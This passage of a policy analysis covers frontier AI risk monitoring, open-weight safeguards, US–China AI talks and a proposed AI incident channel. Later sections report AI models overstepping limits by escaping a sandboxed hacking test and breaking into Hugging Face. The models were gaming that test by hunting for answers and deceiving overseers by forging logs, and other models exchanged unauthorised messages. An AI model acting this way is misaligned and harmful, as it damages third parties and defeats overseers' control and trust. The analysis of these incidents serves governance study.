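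*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early set of results, shows that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low scores in all four areas. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax at first became riskier and later improved. The highest index on record in each area had risen over the previous year, by 17 percent for chemistry, 31 percent for hacking, 38 percent for biology and 50 percent for loss of control.

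In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests may explain part of the increase, because Concordia AI had launched a new version of its platform in July.

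The V4 Pro assessment directly compares the model with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as of late 2026. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models. It had improved at avoiding persuasion about harmful topics but remained clearly behind the others.

The good American scores don't cover the internal models that worry staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, because an outside monitor can only test models it can use. Concordia AI also now earns fees from a company it rates. Its harsh findings on V4 Pro suggest that this has not made it lenient, but a rating system that the whole industry relied on would need income from sources other than the companies it rates.

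### What survives a download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block users and add filters, but it can't do any of this for copies that other people have downloaded. Lawfare reports that research from May 2026 showed how quickly and easily people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

Some safety measures survive publication better than others:

| Safety measure | Does it still work on a downloaded copy? |
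|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring around an online service | No, unless the new user chooses to install them |
| Refusals trained into the model | Only until someone trains them away |
| Leaving out dangerous training data, or weakening a skill | Largely, though more training can restore some of the skill |
| Staged release | Only before the company publishes the weights |

Guardrails matter a great deal for people who use V4 Pro through a protected service, but an attacker can download the model and run it without them. Tencent's limits on training data and Moonshot's cuts to hacking ability are therefore more useful than their modest descriptions suggest.

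Open-weight releases also limit how long American restraint can work. The joint American and British evaluation put Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier, according to another Lawfare article. If that gap holds, in about six months anyone will be able to download a model roughly as capable as today's closed frontier models, without their filters. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems, but only if they know they have it.

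Publishing weights still has benefits. Outsiders can study an open model without the developer's permission. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found measurable early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control. Defenders can also use open models when closed ones refuse to help, as Hugging Face did after the break-in. For Beijing, open models spread Chinese technology and win goodwill abroad. Chinese officials let companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* infers that they did not see these models as an unacceptable risk.

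*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a company opens a model in tiers, and only when there is credible evidence that it can reduce the risks. Zhipu and MiniMax have begun to do something similar. Beijing may eventually require it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports signs of official interest in a tiered system.

### Who checks, and who could insist

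In the United States, California could fine Anthropic or OpenAI under SB 53 if the company ignored a safeguard in its published framework, but the company could rewrite the framework first. The Federal Trade Commission could act if a company kept advertising a safeguard after dropping it. Companies can still choose whether to take part in CAISI's testing.

None of these bodies could have ordered OpenAI to keep its training paused on 2 October. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could take a finished model away from users, but that power does not cover a training run inside the company. The public also has only OpenAI's word that the 35-second halt system works.

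Chinese officials have even less written authority over the autumn measures. No rule requires companies to publish system cards, have outsiders assess frontier risks or reduce their models' hacking ability, so a company could legally drop any of these measures. The CAC can suspend a public service, but it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

State-backed testers do examine some models. In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine as medium risk and four as lower risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT kept most of its results anonymous, so customers could not avoid the riskier models, and the developers of those models faced little embarrassment.

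Beijing's informal influence is probably stronger than its written powers. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned, and cite reports that officials met with large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. A Chinese developer would be unwise to ignore a clear government request. But the heads of these companies say that nobody has pressed them so far to stop releasing their model weights.

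### Should companies be left to do it?

Companies can act faster than governments. OpenAI changed how it trains models within weeks of an incident, while most duties in the SAFE AI Act would not begin for 18 months. Companies also know more about their own systems. The model that got online in September was an unreleased research system, so a regulator who waited for a release date would have learned about it too late. MiniMax was able to discover that M4 could attack the company's network because it had access to both.

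Commercial pressure can even make AI companies more careful. Thorbecke suggests that American technology companies are learning that they can't please investors with products too dangerous to deploy. This pressure works best when customers bear the harm. A bank will stop buying a model that leaks its data, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have dealt with the developer, so their losses don't reduce its sales.

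Competition discourages companies from doing safety work. Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that companies short of computing power are more likely to cut corners, and that American chip controls therefore make safety worse. The developers would benefit from looser controls, but their reasoning is sound, because safety tests use chips that could otherwise train or run a product. In the United States, even Amodei, a chief executive who wants to slow down, feels pressure not to because he fears falling behind China.

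The pauses also don't show how a company would behave if safety required a major sacrifice. OpenAI's first pause was planned for two weeks and its second lasted 11 days, which a company can manage. Stopping for six months while rivals kept training would be much harder, and no leading developer has tried it.

Companies' better knowledge is a good reason to let them choose how to contain or test a model, but not whether to do so, because many of the best-informed people in the industry are asking for outside limits. Sacks is right to be suspicious when executives help to write the rules, but Anthropic would be one of the first companies bound by a government power to block risky training. In China, Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, has made a similar appeal. He said that managing self-improving AI systems would take international cooperation, which no company can arrange alone.

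## What have the two governments agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and create the incident channel. They have not agreed on any rule for how companies should build, test or release a model. The AI dialogue has had one confirmed session, in New York in September 2026. Both governments promised another for November, but neither seems to have published an account of one.

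### The Geneva talks of May 2024

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that their experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the two governments' first official talks on AI.

According to the White House, two technology policy officials led the American side. Tarun Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president. Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. China sent people from five government bodies, including the CAC and the industry ministry, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

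The two sides had different aims for the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with the technical agencies in support. Beijing seemed to see the talks mainly as a way to steady its relations with Washington, much as it had seen earlier talks on climate, while the Americans treated them as a specialised discussion of AI safety, misuse and national security.

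The Americans also raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", which Geopolitechs takes to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips.

Afterwards each government published its own account. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". They issued no joint statement and announced no project or shared rules.

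Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with that statement. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the delegates in Geneva contributed to it.

### Why there was no second round

Both governments showed interest in meeting again. Geopolitechs reported at one point that they had agreed to a second round, but none took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

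Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly blames the choice of people to run the talks. Diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the American side, and no agency that could test frontier models or had authority over them was responsible for keeping the talks going. When the administration changed, Center's post at the State Department disappeared, and the channel ended with it.

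That explains why the channel was easy to lose, but Trump's officials could have opened a new one in 2025. Geopolitechs describes them as lukewarm about AI safety talks and more interested in chips and computing power. That fits their hands-off policy at home until April 2026. According to Concordia AI, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive the talks. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

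### Beijing, May 2026: a decision to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Bessent told CNBC that Mythos was a "step function jump" in the power of American models. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the security authorities, cited it in an essay about the risks that only China and the United States could lead the world in managing.

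Both governments talked about safety around the time of the visit, but they described different aims. Before the summit the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", a comparison similar to one Ding Xuexiang made at Davos in 2025. Bessent described a narrower aim, keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, but he ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment.

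Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but added in the same answer that "we want to have some guardrails".

The only formal announcement of a dialogue on AI came from Beijing. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that Xi and Trump had agreed to launch the government-to-government dialogue. He gave no agenda, date or list of participants. The White House had already published a summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), but Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue. After Trump's June executive order, Asia Society found that Washington still had not issued a parallel statement.

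As far as the official record shows, reports that the two countries signed an AI safety pact in May or June 2026 are wrong. Guo announced an agreement to start talks, which did not begin until September, so officials would have had to negotiate any such pact before their first session.

Bessent had expected a much earlier start, "within the next four to eight weeks". It took 18 weeks from the end of Trump's visit.

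### New York, September 2026: the first session

The dialogue finally opened on Sunday 20 September, in the middle of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the Chinese delegation, met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, for the eighth round of a series mostly about tariffs and investment. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried in China Daily, has one sentence on AI, at the end: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

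Four days later, China's commerce ministry gave the session a more formal status. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, calling it the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations. That description is consistent with the Geneva talks, which took place outside the consultations. A report of the same briefing by 华尔街见闻 adds that He Lifeng and Bessent took part as their countries' lead officials. The spokesman said follow-up work would also go through the trade consultations.

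Neither government published minutes or a joint text. The known substance is an American proposal for an alert system, which Bessent made a priority, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). By the end of the same week, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for such alerts.

Asia Society had predicted that each government's choice of who would run the dialogue would show how it understood the problem. Both chose their trade negotiators, which has advantages. Bessent has influence with the president and authority from him to negotiate. He Lifeng is a vice premier, far senior to the department that led in Geneva, and the trade teams meet often.

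The choice also has disadvantages. The Treasury has traditionally played a small part in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a say. If a tariff dispute led either country to leave the trade talks, the AI dialogue could stop too. The published accounts of the New York session name no one from CAISI, the CAC or any other body that examines AI models. Such people may have attended, but neither government has said so.

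### The two texts of the Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. Xi spoke publicly of keeping AI under human control, while Trump wrote that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". The two governments then put much less in writing than either leader had said.

The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday. China's State Council published an English text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both documents. Xinhua published the Chinese version as the seventh item in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a list of eight points of agreement.

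| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
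| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Both agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" | Yes | Absent from the eight points |

The passages match almost phrase for phrase apart from the names, so officials must have settled the wording together, which the Geneva delegations did not do. Both governments also wrote of the "next" exchange, so they counted the New York session as the first.

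The two governments disagree most clearly over what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list does not mention this agreement and uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, throughout. Either Beijing never agreed, or it agreed and then ignored the point. The difference matters little in practice as long as both governments mean the same technology, but it shows that one government's announcement of a joint decision needs checking against the other's, even on a small matter.

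The difference over the date mattered more. An exchange at any time up to November would satisfy the American wording. China promised one in November itself. The Chinese version of its text is firmer than the English, because it says the next *dialogue* "will be held" that month (下次对话将于今年11月举行).

The texts are equally narrow in scope. They commit the two governments to exchange views, which could cover every danger or none. Neither text mentions loss of control, hacking, biological weapons or the nonstate actors that had worried Bessent in May, and neither repeats Xi's phrase about human control. The White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and the Chinese text does not define one either.

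The AI item on the Chinese list is less developed than other items and contains no figure, named official or result. On trade, the two governments agreed on reciprocal tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods. They also backed a joint Board of Trade, which began work that week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On drugs, Beijing reported that police from the two countries had jointly solved several cases and arrested dozens of suspects.

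After the summit, the two governments described the dialogue differently to their own audiences. Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. His warning suggests that some officials would resist turning an exchange of views into shared rules, although it is hard to see how a dialogue with only two members and no power over either could become global governance.

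### Did the November session take place?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a prepared speech that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which quotes the speech. As of 17 November, the AI talks had not yet taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

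Thorbecke reports that China's official account of the leaders' talks had one line on AI, about closer coordination against its security risks and keeping the technology "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he didn't describe any. Back in Washington, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

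These accounts don't contradict one another, but they hardly overlap. China's doesn't mention guardrails, and Trump's remark doesn't make clear whether he meant rules for companies, limits on weapons or just the incident channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit he opposed global regulation that could control or restrict AI. He could consistently want guardrails with China and oppose global ones. But he had also said in September that he wanted no change, so his use of the word "guardrails" is weak evidence that he and Xi agreed on anything specific.

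All of this describes a conversation between two presidents, and there is no public confirmation that the AI dialogue met as a separate session with its own participants and agenda. Thorbecke, writing on 1 December, says only that the safety talks "were supposed to take place" alongside the leaders' meeting. Neither government appears to have named anyone who attended such talks, reported the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected, or set a date for another round.

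Officials most likely let the presidents' conversation take the place of a second session, perhaps with some informal talks as well. Chinese state media reported the New York session within a day, and the commerce ministry named the people who led it that same week, so a second session that followed the same pattern should have produced a similar report. The lack of a report does not prove that no session took place, because Bessent was in Shenzhen and could have discussed AI with his Chinese counterpart in an hour between other meetings, much as he had in New York.

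If so, the White House could say it had kept its word, since it had promised only an "exchange" by November and had already used that term loosely for the New York session. Beijing would find that harder to say, because it had promised a further round of the dialogue in November. Neither government has publicly accused the other of missing the date.

### How far each agreement goes

On the five-level scale, the joint record looks like this:

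| Item | What the governments published | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Separate accounts | Statement |
| Decision to start a dialogue, May 2026 | A Chinese announcement | Commitment |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Matching passages in two texts | Institution or procedure |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Matching passages in two texts | Commitment |
| "Super intelligence" as a shared name | An American announcement | Statement |
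| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | No text | Statement |

The Geneva talks rank low because they produced nothing permanent, although they fulfilled the promise Biden and Xi made at Woodside. The dialogue ranks higher because it has lead officials, a place in the trade consultations and one confirmed session. It barely qualifies for that rank, since the governments have published no membership, agenda or timetable beyond November 2026.

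None of these items is a binding rule. There is also no evidence that either government has used them to warn the other, or that the talks have led a company to delay a risky release. Secret cheating, the usual worry about agreements between rivals, is hardly a concern yet, because neither government has promised anything it could secretly break. Verification would become a problem only if the talks went further.

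### Do the talks matter?

Thorbecke sees very little substance in the two governments' agreements. Thorbecke writes that keeping humans in charge of major military actions "feels like the lowest imaginable bar" for the two AI superpowers, and dismisses Trump's guardrails with sarcasm. Thorbecke expects each side's self-interest to achieve more than a top-down accord, and thinks researchers and companies in both countries could share safety information without a treaty.

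The timeline supports this scepticism. In the 28 months between Geneva and New York, AI went from a subject for experts to one that three presidential meetings in a single year had to cover. From Geneva to early December 2026, officials held two confirmed sessions and produced a few sentences of shared text. The dialogue now takes place within a trade relationship that remains shaky. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal were already testing that relationship the day after the Shenzhen meeting.

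Other observers think the sceptics expect too much of a first year. CBS News reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up because these could stop disputes from escalating. Da Wei, who heads Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Chinese state television in *中美达成八点成果共识 向世界释放哪些信号？* (2026) that the dialogue and the arrangement for reporting incidents were "especially important" results. Da was speaking to a domestic audience that expected good news, so his praise is weak evidence that talks can produce results. The American alert proposal is better evidence, because it went quickly from Bessent's meeting to a presidential agreement.

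Xiao Qian, Da's colleague at the same centre, offers a fairer standard than a grand treaty. In an article just before the May summit, which Concordia AI summarises, Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and listed narrower steps:

- technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of models
- exercises in which the two countries rehearse an AI crisis, together or in parallel
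- talks on terms and on how to classify risks
- a way to communicate about AI incidents

Xiao cares about the last step because one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Of the steps on this list, the governments have promised the fourth, and Bessent has said he expects the first. The governments have announced nothing on joint exercises and have not agreed on terms, even for the technology itself.

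The process may matter to Beijing as much as the results. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, also in Concordia AI's summary, argues that China would exchange incident reports and testing methods but would not let Washington "unilaterally" define the terms. If Cai is right, American officials can't simply send Beijing a list of dangerous abilities to test for. The two sides would have to work out the list together, and they need somewhere to do that. This is the best argument for a standing dialogue, even one that has produced little so far.

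That argument supports regular talks, though, and these are not yet regular. The Geneva meeting had warm words, leaders' support and a stated wish to continue, but no second meeting followed. The new dialogue has more senior leaders and an agreed text, but if no session took place in November, it has so far met only once, as the Geneva delegates did. On the present evidence, the sceptics are closer to the truth about what the governments have achieved, but they are wrong if they conclude that the talks should be dropped.

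Asia Society warns that support from leaders creates "a channel, not a process" unless there are agencies to carry out the work. CAISI is the natural candidate on the American side because it has the most experience testing frontier models. But in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the executive order into effect.

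No single Chinese body is an obvious partner for it, because the CAC has the authority but the research network CnAISDA has the expertise. Asia Society expects the two countries to need one to two years to agree on even a loose set of arrangements. Technical bodies would compare tests, and senior officials would oversee their work. It suggests starting with hacking and the misuse of biology, since both governments already recognise those risks. Bessent and He Lifeng could begin by naming the people who would compare the tests.

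## Could the planned AI incident channel work?

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create is meant for cases where one country's AI system does something alarming and the other country's government must decide whether it is under attack. By late 2026 the channel had no publicly named staff and no definition of an incident. Even if the two governments fix that, they will depend on AI companies to report accidents, because a government can't warn its rival about an accident it doesn't know about.

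A crisis channel does not prevent accidents. An earlier article in Lawfare argued for hotlines as a backup for when prevention fails. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, write that a government could use such a line to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The government receiving the message would then have a reason to wait before striking back.

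### What the two governments have settled

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the two countries planned to send each other rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A working channel would need:

- staff who can answer at any hour
- a definition of an incident serious enough to report
- a deadline for reporting it
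- a rule on what the receiving government may publish or pass on to its own companies
- an agreed response, such as confirming receipt and checking the facts before retaliating

A week after the speech, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not cover staffing, the threshold for an alert or what should happen after one. Bessent promised speed but gave no deadline, and neither government has published a rule on disclosure. The opinion article *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to answering the staffing question. It describes the channel as an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical body.

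Bessent's remarks in October also suggest that the work had barely begun. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that he "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Both governments had announced a week earlier that they had already agreed on a channel. On 18 November, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) still described setting up the channel as something Trump and Xi might discuss in Shenzhen that week. The two sides' public statements about that meeting mentioned no staff, definition or opening date for the channel.

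### What made the Cold War channels useful

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line in June 1963. It carried written text, which reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Operators tested it around the clock by sending passages of literature.

The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that this was their only purpose. Soviet forces in the area could check his claim by watching where the aircraft went.

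The hotline let the leaders talk but did not require them to. The US-Soviet agreement of September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war required the two governments to report some incidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also promised advance notice of certain missile launches, and either could ask the other for information about an unexplained event.

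In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals. The centres handle routine messages, such as missile launch notices, that don't need a president's attention. Al-Sayed describes the present American and Russian centres as secure links that operate day and night and send short messages in fixed formats. Fixed formats let an officer fill in a form without first negotiating its wording. Routine traffic also keeps the staff in practice and makes each message less alarming.

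### The US-China lines that went unanswered

The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Elmgren and Koh from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists occasions when these links failed. China did not answer American calls on the leaders' hotline after US aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. The military link went unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even in calm periods, arranging a call takes 48 hours' notice.

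Better equipment would not have solved this. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer." Beijing has also used silence to show displeasure. Elmgren and Koh note that it cancelled several military dialogues in 2022 in retaliation for Pelosi's visit, which made the defence link useless in practice even though Beijing never formally suspended it.

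A channel that depends on He Lifeng's willingness to take a call could fail in the same way. The lesson of the 1987 centres is that junior officials should be able to send and acknowledge a factual notice before their leaders have decided what to think about it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best available test of the idea is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out and, without being told to, entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the hacking test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible, and the models obtained a limited amount of private data.

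Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. In its 16 July announcement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that an autonomous AI system had carried it out from start to finish. It did not know whose model it was. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company could not tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

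OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, partly by luck. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them in the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

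### If the victim had been Chinese

Suppose the models had broken into a similar company in Hangzhou, on the same dates, and the incident channel had been working.

| July 2026 | What happened | What the governments could have told each other |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | The models find login details and spread through the victim's systems | Washington has nothing to report, because OpenAI does not know |
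| By the 16th | The victim detects the intrusion and announces it | Beijing could ask whether an American system is responsible. Washington could reply only that it is checking |
| 19 | OpenAI gets an alert and starts stopping the tests | Washington could report a possible link, if OpenAI tells it and someone makes the connection |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in | Washington could confirm that an American company's test went wrong |
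| 21 | OpenAI tells the public | Beijing could read the same facts in the news |

On these dates, an admission through the channel would have come about a day before OpenAI's public statement. A question from Beijing would have been more valuable. If Chinese officials had sent the stolen credentials and a description of the intruder on 15 July, American officials could have asked the few developers with models that capable to search their records. OpenAI might then have found the problem four days before its own alarm went off. The 1971 agreement allowed for such questions, and an AI channel should too.

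The notice of 20 July could have been short. It would have named the victim, given the approximate start of the intrusion, and stated that no American agency had ordered it. It would also have given the time OpenAI shut the models down, listed the accounts and internet addresses involved, and set a time for the next update. It is unclear who would have sent the notice. Bessent and He Lifeng cannot monitor the channel all day, and 19 July was a Sunday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The two governments would also need responders who can be reached that quickly on any day.

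### Telling an accident from an attack

Chinese officials would have had good reason to doubt that notice, because an American intelligence agency caught breaking into a Chinese company might also blame a faulty test. The models' behaviour would not have shown whether the explanation was true, since collecting passwords and private data looks like espionage whatever the reason for it.

Washington could have made its account more believable by giving Beijing facts to check for itself, as Johnson did in 1967. The victim's records would show whether the intruder had used the listed accounts and whether it had searched for answers to a hacking test or for trade secrets. The Americans' records would be weaker evidence. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part and tried to hide their tracks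 by forging logs.

Outside investigators could help later. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own study of the models' behaviour on 26 August. That was more than five weeks after the break-in became public, too late for an official deciding whether to retaliate. So in the first few days the channel could have given Beijing enough checkable information to justify waiting for better evidence, but not proof that the intrusion was an accident.

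### What companies tell their governments

The Cold War notices concerned weapons that belonged to the governments sending them. Al-Sayed considers this the main limit of the nuclear model, because frontier AI belongs to private companies and the United States regulates them lightly. Some of the year's break-ins became known only because companies reported themselves, sometimes months later. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel modelled on the 1987 centres is pointless without state regulation that makes AI companies accountable.

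The Hugging Face case mostly supports Al-Sayed, although "pointless" goes too far, since Beijing's question could have been useful even without a reporting law. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with Hugging Face and outside advisers but did not mention telling any government. American state laws might not have required OpenAI to report the incident, because their reporting duties mostly depend on actual harm.

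Information can also get stuck inside a company. In late May, an OpenAI team saw models exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious this was, and testing resumed a few days later. A reporting law would therefore have to make someone at the company responsible for recognising incidents as well as reporting them.

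*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities understand the systems but governments have the authority to manage a crisis. A source told Chen that before the September talks, Washington had floated asking American and Chinese developers to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. That might work between companies that trust each other, but an American company might hesitate to call a Chinese rival about its own model's break-in without its government's approval.

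### What should count as an incident

Bessent has spoken only of "serious" incidents. Elmgren and Koh define an incident more fully, as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, is more precise about which incidents companies would have to report. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, these are incidents involving at least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or a loss-of-control scenario. Incidents during "structured testing" don't count.

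Neither threshold clearly covers the July break-in. It killed nobody and probably did not require a large-scale response. The models' attempts to hide what they had done might meet one of the bill's triggers, but they escaped during a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. Yet if the victim had been Chinese, Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for an attack.

The two governments should use the channel to report any case in which an AI system from one country enters computers in the other without permission, whether or not it was part of a test. The amount of damage should not be the main criterion, because a small intrusion into a power company's network could be more dangerous politically than an expensive failure at home. The governments could keep a higher threshold for accidents that stay within one country.

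### Who should run it

Most of the proposals are deliberately modest. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. The channel would not slow AI development in either country and would have no enforcement or verification. It is easier to agree on because neither government gives up anything, but without enforcement, either one could stay silent when a warning matters most.

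In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also draws on Cold War crisis contacts. LaRoche worries that Washington and Beijing share no criteria for when to send a notice and no understanding of how to respond to one. A technical failure could look like an attack even with a line open. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hold back even those.

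MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) proposes limiting the dialogue to an exchange of technical practices, perhaps with a promise to make contact between meetings if something urgent happens. Xiao would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a larger body that would agree on definitions, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Its model is the regular US-China talks on military safety at sea. Those talks show that narrow, scheduled meetings can last, but Beijing cancelled them, along with other dialogues, over Pelosi's visit.

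Elmgren and Koh have the most practical plan for staffing. The US State Department, which already hosts the nuclear centre, would work with CAISI, and China's foreign ministry would work with the CAC. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are usually the first to be disrupted in a political dispute. Baptista and Chen report that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University instead proposes a military hotline, because automated cyber defences could escalate a clash faster than people can intervene. For an accident at a company like OpenAI, the civilian plan is better, since the armed forces would have to get their information from the same civilian sources.

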